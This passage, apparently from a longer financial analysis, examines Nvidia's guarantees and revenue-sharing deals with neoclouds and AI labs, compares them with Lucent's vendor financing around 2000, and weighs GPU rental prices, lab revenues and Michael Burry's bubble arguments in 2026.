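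By November, Michael Burry considered the way customers were paying for AI a bigger problem than the scandal that forced Huang out. He estimated that large technology companies had committed to spend more than $3 trillion on AI in the future (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Says Nvidia’s Biggest Problem Isn’t Jensen Huang*).

### Nvidia's memo, a year later

Over the weekend of 22–23 November 2025, Nvidia sent Wall Street analysts a seven-page reply to Burry and a lesser-known writer who had accused it of fraud. Nvidia rejected comparisons with Enron, WorldCom and Lucent. On Lucent, it wrote that it "does not rely on vendor financing arrangements to grow revenue". Burry responded, "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron. It is clearly Cisco," SemiWiki reports. Chanos was not convinced either, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*.

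Nvidia's deals since then have weakened several of its statements.

| Nvidia's position in November 2025 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| It has one guarantee, for at most $860 million | Its guarantees reached $118 billion in October 2026 |
| Customers pay within 53 days on average | The average was 60 days in July 2026 |
| Its investments are a small fraction of revenue | It added a net $31 billion to its private holdings in six months, 44% of its free cash flow |
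| It doesn't provide most of the financing for companies it invests in | Probably still true, but its promises now help some of them borrow the rest |
| It doesn't rely on vendor financing to grow | Kress expects labs that need Nvidia's backing to bring in about a quarter of fiscal 2028 business |

Payment times have changed little, but the guarantees have grown 137-fold. Even in 2025, a reader of the memo could have underestimated Nvidia's support for its customers, because the $860 million didn't include Nvidia's $26 billion of commitments to buy cloud services.

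The last statement is true in a narrow sense. Nvidia described typical vendor financing as an arrangement in which customers pay over several years, and its own customers still pay soon after delivery. But a neocloud that borrows from a bank on the strength of Nvidia's promise also pays for its chips over several years, by repaying the bank.

Burry has criticized a $5.4 billion sale of GPUs for which Nvidia supplied $1.9 billion of the funding, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Nvidia's 35% share doesn't contradict what it wrote about providing most of the financing, but it is still a lot of money for a seller to put into its own sale.

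### Where the comparison holds

The comparison with Lucent helps explain how Nvidia's losses could come at the same time, but it is a poor basis for predicting that those losses would endanger the company.

| | Lucent, September 2000 | Nvidia, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financing promised | $8.1 billion | $150 billion |
| Compared with a year's revenue | 28% | 32% |
| Compared with a year's gross profit | 69% | 43% |
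| Yearly cash flow | −$0.7 billion from operations | About $140 billion of free cash flow |

The Nvidia column includes guarantees and neocloud commitments but not Nvidia's investments. The figures are based on annualized revenue from the October quarter, an assumed 75% gross margin, and cash flow from early 2026.

Relative to revenue, Nvidia has promised slightly more than Lucent did. Without the Ohio guarantee, Nvidia's promises would be only about 10% of a year's revenue.

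**Loans and guarantees.** Loans made up 83% of the customer financing Lucent had promised, while Nvidia has mostly offered guarantees, which it pays only if something goes wrong. But customers had drawn only a quarter of Lucent's promised financing by September 2000, yet Lucent set aside about $4 billion for bad debts and customer financing over fiscal 2000 to 2002. Nvidia had paid nothing by October 2026, which is only mildly reassuring because a supplier that has paid out little can still lose a lot.

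Lucent reported a profit in 1999 and 2000, but its operations used more cash than they produced in both years, so they couldn't fund its loans to customers. Nvidia had $8.4 billion of long-term debt in late 2025 and sold $25 billion of bonds in June 2026, but it could repay all of this with about three months of free cash flow. Lucent's provisions for losses came to half of the customer financing it had promised in 2000. If Nvidia lost the same proportion of its commitments, it would lose $75 billion, or about six months of free cash flow. That would be a serious loss, but Nvidia could cover it unless its sales also collapsed.

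The carriers installed far more capacity than their customers needed, whereas Kress said in August that Nvidia's chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". This difference is important, but it could disappear if Burry is right that today's demand is temporary.

Burry estimates that companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 because Nvidia releases new chips every 12 to 18 months. According to Dubach's *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*, Nvidia replied in its memo that customers still made heavy use of its A100 chips from 2020. Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data tracks GPU rents, says in Duprey's *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (2026) that rents for some older GPUs have risen. But the increase comes from a shortage, and Duprey notes that Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips could ease it.

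AI chips age faster than telecom equipment. That hurts a lender who has to sell them after a default, but it also means a glut of old chips would compete with Nvidia's new ones for less time.

Three customers, including Winstar and One.Tel, accounted for about 60% of Lucent's provisions in fiscal 2001. Nvidia's promises are even more concentrated, with 70% of the total depending on OpenAI. As at Lucent, customers would probably default when new orders were also falling.

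Sales to hyperscalers might not make up the difference. Lucent's equivalent customers, the big phone companies, cut their spending in the same year that the start-ups failed.

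## Does Nvidia's support create the demand? The argument over a bubble

Lucent's customers failed because too few people paid to use their networks. Nvidia's customers will do better only if enough people pay for their computing. From the first week of the July offer, commentators disagreed about how likely that was.

### Reactions to the July offer

Nishball and colleagues, whose firm sells data and advice to lenders, made the most detailed case that the offer is useful finance. They acknowledged that Nvidia takes part of the revenue, but wrote that "without the backstop, there would be no cluster". HotHardware's *NVIDIA Disrupts Tech Supply Chain With New GPU Revenue Sharing Model* was also favourable and described the revenue share as "a permanent stake in the mine".

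Jander (2026), in *What's Up with NVIDIA's Latest Financial Model?*, expected small buyers to benefit, because neoclouds with cheaper credit can afford to offer shorter contracts. Nvidia's shares fell on the day of the announcement, but the offer may not have been the main reason. Bloomberg reported that day that Meta was setting up a business to sell computing, which some investors took as a sign that Meta had bought more GPUs than it needed. That week, SemiAnalysis also reported manufacturing problems with a future Nvidia system.

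Others objected to what Nvidia charges for its help. Luke James, in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers to take a cut of AI cloud revenue*, called the arrangement a way to "double-dip" on the same silicon. He wrote that a supplier with 75% gross margins now "reaches into its customers' income statements for a second helping of cash". In return, Nvidia insures the neocloud against empty machines and takes a share only of revenue above the floor. But a neocloud can owe shares of its revenue to more than one investor. James points out that Sharon AI had already agreed to share revenue with another investor, Digital Alpha, in return for up to $200 million.

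The sharpest criticism about demand came from The State of AI, which concluded that "Nvidia is manufacturing its own customer base" and said auditors might ask how much of the industry's growth is "Nvidia's balance sheet reflected back at itself".

Nvidia's support can create buyers for its chips. Sharon AI could not have planned for 40,000 GPUs on its own credit. But neoclouds buy GPUs to rent them to others, and Nvidia's guarantee does not create demand from those renters.

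Some of Nvidia's supporters agree that its help increases sales. Morningstar's *Nvidia*, a stock analysis from late July, welcomed the guarantees partly because they should let Nvidia "sell more AI gear". Its analysts, who owned no shares in the companies they discussed, thought investors should watch such deals but did not consider AI demand illusory.

TNW warned that a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's income from both chip sales and its share of the rent. Under the revenue floor, Nvidia would also have to pay for unrented machines.

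### What GPUs rent for

If neoclouds had more machines than customers, rents should fall, so GPU rental prices are some of the best public evidence about demand.

Nvidia cites a 38% rise in the price of a one-year H100 rental, from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026. The H100 is a generation older than Blackwell, so one would normally expect its rent to fall. Nvidia also cites a rise in the median price of rentals without a long contract, from roughly $2.00 in October 2025 to $2.70 in June 2026.

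Nvidia has an obvious interest in these numbers, but other price data point the same way. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The advertised figure came from only 36 listings, and companies don't always get the price they ask for, so the transaction index is probably the better guide. The index was 17% above Nvidia's March figure, although the contracts may differ in length.

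Newer chips became more expensive in the autumn. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives prices from two index providers for the B200, a Blackwell GPU.

| GPU and measure | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year rental (Nvidia) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | +38% |
| H100, on-demand median (Nvidia) | $2.00, October 2025 | $2.70, June 2026 | +35% |
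| B200 (Ornn) | $6.38, about September 2026 | $8.92, early December 2026 | +40% |
| B200 (SemiAnalysis) | $5.52, about September 2026 | $6.62, early December 2026 | +20% |

Ornn's and SemiAnalysis's prices for the same chip differ by more than $2 an hour, so such measures are still rough. SemiAnalysis explains in *The Great GPU Shortage* that its index relies on surveys of neoclouds and their customers. The firm also helps AI labs find GPUs to rent, so it knows the market well but profits from activity in it.

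Rents rose even though supply was growing quickly. Neoclouds were on course to expand from about three gigawatts to eight during 2026, and hyperscalers were building too, so demand must have grown even faster. This also weakens the worry about Meta, because other companies evidently wanted any GPUs it had to spare.

Nvidia's guarantees could in theory hold GPU rents up, because a neocloud has no reason to accept less than its guaranteed price. Floors like Sharon AI's had no such effect in 2026, because its average of $2.33 an hour is far below the market rent for a Blackwell GPU. Nvidia could still raise rents by investing in AI labs, which can then bid more for computing. High rents are therefore evidence that GPUs are scarce, but they can't be used to tell where the renters got their money.

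### Signs of weakness in November

Some prices began to fall in late November. Parekh wrote that Anthropic was returning chips it had rented from SpaceX, which also runs AI data centres, and that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11. Even the lower price is above Ornn's figure for the B200, so SpaceX may have been charging unusually high rents before. Anthropic had blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for its third-quarter operating loss, so returning costly chips would make sense even if demand from its customers were higher than ever.

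A US rule that took effect on 19 November also freed some GPUs by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing to Chinese companies. The head of General Compute, a neocloud, estimated that about one gigawatt might return to the market, Сизов reports. That is an eighth of the capacity neoclouds expected to have by the end of 2026, but the executive did not expect it to cause a serious glut. Ornn saw a single small drop in on-demand prices when the rule arrived.

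The effect on Nvidia could be larger. Some investment-bank analysts thought the rule could cut its sales by as much as $66 billion in 2027, nearly a tenth of its August forecast for fiscal 2028. Nvidia had already excluded data-centre sales in China from that forecast, but Chinese customers could still rent its chips in other countries.

Token prices are harder to interpret. AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during 2026. Rents rose while token prices fell, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

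Rising GPU rents and falling token prices reduce the margins of companies that rent GPUs and sell tokens. Suppose a GPU costs $6 an hour to rent and produces four million tokens an hour, which sell for $2 per million. The company renting it takes in $8 an hour and has $2 left after rent. If the rent rises to $8 and the token price falls to $1 per million, the GPU has to produce eight million tokens an hour to cover the rent.

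That may be possible, because better software and newer chips produce more tokens per hour. Kress said on the August call that Vera Rubin systems would cut the cost per token by a factor of 35 compared with the best Blackwell systems. If the actual reduction is anything like that, token prices can fall a long way without making AI unprofitable. A company locked into a long contract for older GPUs would have a harder time staying profitable.

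### Whose money pays the rent

Demand from hyperscalers is the easiest to explain without Nvidia's support. Microsoft and Meta have signed more than $120 billion of contracts with neoclouds, according to I/O Fund, and they don't need Nvidia's money to pay for them. CoreWeave and Nebius, the two neoclouds that I/O Fund examines, aim to have 2.5 to 2.7 gigawatts connected or running by the end of 2026, about a third of the total for all neoclouds. So a large part of the industry has customers that can pay.

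But a hyperscaler may be renting the machines out to an AI lab. If the lab fails, the neocloud still gets its rent until the contract ends, but the hyperscaler loses its customer and probably won't renew. On the August call, Kress put cloud companies' backlog of signed but undelivered business at more than $2 trillion. In November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 45% of the backlog, though some of the commitments may be to other suppliers.

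The labs' own revenue is therefore crucial, and Anthropic's is the best evidence that outsiders pay them. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. Its operating loss was $567 million, so revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs, which would not be true of a company that merely passed its investors' money on to chip suppliers.

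Anthropic would need 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace to pay its $895 billion in commitments. Spread over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, a third more than its current annual revenue, not counting salaries. Anthropic can manage this if it keeps growing quickly, but its quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%.

Start-ups are further from covering their own costs. Kress said in August that nearly 20 companies building on Nvidia's platform, including Cursor and Together AI, had annualized revenue above $1 billion, up from 13 at the end of 2025. That is encouraging, but some of this money is counted as revenue twice, since Together AI's customers include other AI companies.

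Venture capital is much larger. If investors put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026 and 70% of it goes on computing, as Kress estimated, computing gets more than $280 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $75.2 billion in the quarter to April, according to Miami Herald's *Michael Burry warns Nvidia's AI demand may be temporary*, and $89 billion in the next quarter. The venture money would therefore cover all of Nvidia's data-centre sales over about the same period, with at least $116 billion left over.

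The comparison is rough, because start-ups spend the money over several years and some of it pays for electricity, buildings and rival chips. Still, the venture figures that Kress presented as a sign of strength also show how much of the demand depends on investors' confidence. Estrada (2026) reports in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* that Dan Ives of the investment firm Yorkville Ives said the August results showed that "monetization is happening quicker than expected". But Nvidia's sales can't show whether the customers buying its chips are making money with them.

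Some of the investors' money also comes from Nvidia, which supplied $30 billion of OpenAI's $110 billion funding round, according to Tom's Hardware. On 27 July Nvidia announced an investment in Safe Superintelligence, a secretive lab founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) quotes Nvidia as saying that the arrangement would let the lab increase its computing "by an order of magnitude". Outsiders can't tell how much of that increase customers will pay for. The critics' description of circular financing fits this case well.

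### What Nvidia could sell without its support

Nvidia expects a quarter of its fiscal 2028 business to come from labs it supports. If it withdrew that support, it would not lose all of that business, because other customers are waiting for chips.

On the August call, Kress said customers' forecasts implied that sales would double in fiscal 2028, but Nvidia expected to have only enough supply for about 70% growth. Nvidia forecast revenue of $690 billion to $700 billion for that year, so customers wanted roughly $820 billion of products.

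If Nvidia stopped supporting the labs and they bought nothing, demand would fall by $175 billion to $645 billion, about $50 billion less than Nvidia could supply. By this estimate, Nvidia's support for the labs accounts for about 7% of the year's sales. Nvidia would still sell everything it could make if the labs could finance even 30% of their purchases without its support.

The estimate could easily be too low. Customers often ask for more than they need when a product is scarce, and if they exaggerated their needs by a tenth, the $50 billion shortfall would more than double. Some hyperscalers also buy chips to serve the same labs, and would cut their orders if those labs shrank. The estimate also leaves out neoclouds that rely on Nvidia's guarantees, and it applies only while chips are scarce.

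### Are the sales fictitious?

People who call AI a bubble can mean several things, the most serious being that some of Nvidia's sales aren't real. Michael Burry encouraged this reading when he dismissed Nvidia's apparent strength as "all Fugazi", slang for fake. Webull quoted the remark in its coverage of the July offer.

Burry's main example was the $5.4 billion sale to which Nvidia contributed $1.9 billion. The buyer was Valor Compute Infrastructure, which the investment firm Valor Equity Partners created in January 2026 to buy more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for the AI lab xAI to use. According to the Miami Herald, Burry was not alleging fraud. He objected that a structure with 8 to 12 steps moved the credit risk off balance sheets and onto people who had not knowingly accepted it. Readon's *Nvidia* likewise argues that the chips and the revenue are real but the risk has moved to where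 it is less visible.

The cash flows are also evidence against calling this sale fictitious. Investors and lenders other than Nvidia supplied $3.5 billion. At a 75% gross margin, the chips cost Nvidia $1.35 billion to make. Even if its $1.9 billion stake became worthless, Nvidia would still gain about $2.15 billion in cash.

The case that sales are fictitious would be stronger if customers had never wanted the chips, as Winstar didn't want some of Lucent's products, or if large numbers of GPUs sat unused. Rising GPU rents make idle GPUs unlikely for now. However, 中财网 reports fears that chip supply could outgrow data-centre capacity, which could leave chips in boxes for months after Nvidia had reported the revenue. Investors could check for this by comparing Nvidia's shipments with the capacity that customers have switched on.

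### Is credit bringing demand forward?

A weaker claim is that customers really want the chips, but easy credit lets them buy years earlier than they otherwise would. Suppose a neocloud could afford 10,000 GPUs a year from its own profits. If a lender lets it buy 30,000 in the first year, Nvidia sells it three times as many that year and none for the next two. The sales are real, but anyone who expected 30,000 every year would badly overestimate Nvidia's future sales.

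The venture funding and Nvidia's guarantees both fit this claim. The shortage limits how far it applies, because Nvidia can't bring forward sales of chips it doesn't have. But Nvidia and its suppliers base production on customers' demand forecasts. If credit inflates those forecasts, the industry could build too much capacity and discover the mistake only after the shortage ends.

By the autumn, only some borrowers could get cheap credit. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, report that 96% of CoreWeave's debt carried an interest rate of about 7%, because most of its customers had top credit ratings. Buyers of its ordinary bonds wanted 15% to 16%, a difference of at least $80 million a year on $1 billion of debt. Lenders were therefore distinguishing sharply between borrowers, not funding every GPU project.

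This makes Nvidia's support more important for younger companies. By October, Nvidia had begun to offer shorter-term support in return for a smaller share of revenue, according to Parekh. Shorter guarantees would reduce Nvidia's risk, but a lender with a six-year loan would have to rely on the neocloud's own customers for repayment once the guarantee ended. If neoclouds can borrow on those terms, that would be good evidence that their business is viable without Nvidia's support.

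Burry's claim is about usage as well as credit. *Michael Burry Goes After Nvidia Again* (Malik, 2026) reports that in May he attributed the temporary demand to benchmarking, "trace-harvesting" and "tokenmaxxing". Trace-harvesting roughly means recording how models carry out tasks so that developers can train other models on the records. Tokenmaxxing means using as many tokens as possible, whether or not the work needs them. If Burry is right, usage should fall once companies have collected their data and started to watch their bills.

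That had not happened by early December. 中财网 reported that some trackers had found token use growing more slowly, whereas Morningstar had described it in July as rising exponentially. Slower growth would be the first sign to expect if Burry were right, but fast-growing products also slow down as they get bigger.

Hyerczyk (2026), in *Nasdaq Index*, reports Burry's further argument that Nvidia gets paid today while its customers carry the future risk. This describes an ordinary chip sale well, but it fits the July offer less well, because under a revenue floor Nvidia takes back some of that risk.

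### Are the assets too expensive?

Investors could also be paying too much for shares in the companies that benefit from demand, even if that demand is real and lasting. Readon points out that Cisco, Burry's favourite precedent, remained a large business even though its shares fell more than 80% from their peak.

The failed Firmus listing is good evidence for this claim, at least for neoclouds. Parekh reports that Lambda also pulled or postponed its share sale, and that SB Energy and Nscale published plans to list in September but had not gone ahead by late October. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* asked how many young cloud companies the market, and Nvidia, could support. Customers were still competing for GPUs at the time, so a lack of demand for computing does not explain investors' reluctance.

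Rental prices are a more precise reason for caution. According to Nishball and colleagues' July figures, a GB300 costs about 40% less per hour on a six-year contract than on a short one, so market participants evidently expect rents to fall a lot. An investor who values a neocloud as if today's short-term rents will last is likely to overpay.

The same problem affects estimates of how fast GPUs pay for themselves. 中财网 gives about nine months, using early December prices. At $8.92 an hour, a GPU rented around the clock earns about $59,000 in nine months. At the $4.16 an hour in Sharon AI's August contract for similar chips, earning that much takes 19 months. That is still quick, but the owner also has to cover electricity, staff, the building and interest out of the $59,000.

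It is harder to say whether Nvidia's own shares were too expensive. Morningstar valued them at $280, and they closed at $227.98 on 27 August, according to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Points to Nvidia's $105B OpenAI Guarantee* (2026). Burry responded to the Ohio guarantee with "Whistling past the graveyard". He was betting heavily against AI companies but had also bought options that would pay off if Nvidia's shares rose, to limit his losses if he was wrong.

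Readon also cites the Shiller price-earnings ratio, which compares share prices with ten years of average earnings after inflation. It stood at about 41.6 for the S&P 500 in May 2026, very high by historical standards. But the ratio covers 500 companies and uses past earnings, so it is a poor way to value a company whose revenue has doubled in a year.

The claim of overpricing had the best evidence of the three by December, at least for neoclouds. The claim that credit brings demand forward is plausible but hard to test while chips are scarce. Little evidence supported the claim of fictitious sales.

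### How losses could spread

An overpriced share mostly hurts its buyer, but losses spread more widely when borrowed money is involved or when many companies depend on the same customer.

Nishball and colleagues forecast more than $7 trillion of AI debt by 2029, over half the size of the $13 trillion market for US mortgage-backed debt. They may be too optimistic about growth, but even half the debt they forecast would matter to banks, insurers and pension funds.

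If a neocloud fails and its lender rents out the GPUs at a discount, other neoclouds have to lower their prices when contracts come up for renewal, and the chips that secure their loans lose value. Their lenders ask for more security or refuse to lend again, which pushes the next-weakest company towards failure. Nvidia's guarantees interrupt this process as long as Nvidia pays, but if several large customers fail together, the guarantees concentrate the losses in Nvidia.

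Axios summarizes the logic of circular deals as "everything's fine unless one of us has a problem". The State of AI adds that Nvidia is building up risks like a lender's without a lender's capital requirements. A bank that guaranteed so much would have to hold capital against possible losses, but Nvidia decides for itself how much to hold. Its very large cash flow does give it more protection than most lenders have.

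Losses could also spread through Nvidia's share price. On 27 July, its shares fell about 4.5% by late morning after reports that it might guarantee $250 billion for OpenAI. Nvidia was worth around $5 trillion, so its market value fell by about $225 billion, almost as much as the reported guarantee and well above the $105 billion that Nvidia eventually promised. Anyone with a pension invested in a US stock index probably lost a little that morning, even if they had lent nothing to a neocloud.

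The BIS, the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve all examined these connections in 2026. The European Central Bank warned that underlying demand is hard to gauge, which would make it hard for lenders to tell how much they could lose. The Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion of commitments that mostly don't count as debt, so a lender that looks only at a company's balance sheet could badly underestimate what the company has promised.

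No regulator had opened an inquiry into the revenue-sharing program by late August, and none appears to have issued a rule aimed at this kind of financing by early December. The November export rule affected the GPU rental market, but its purpose was to limit China's access to computing.
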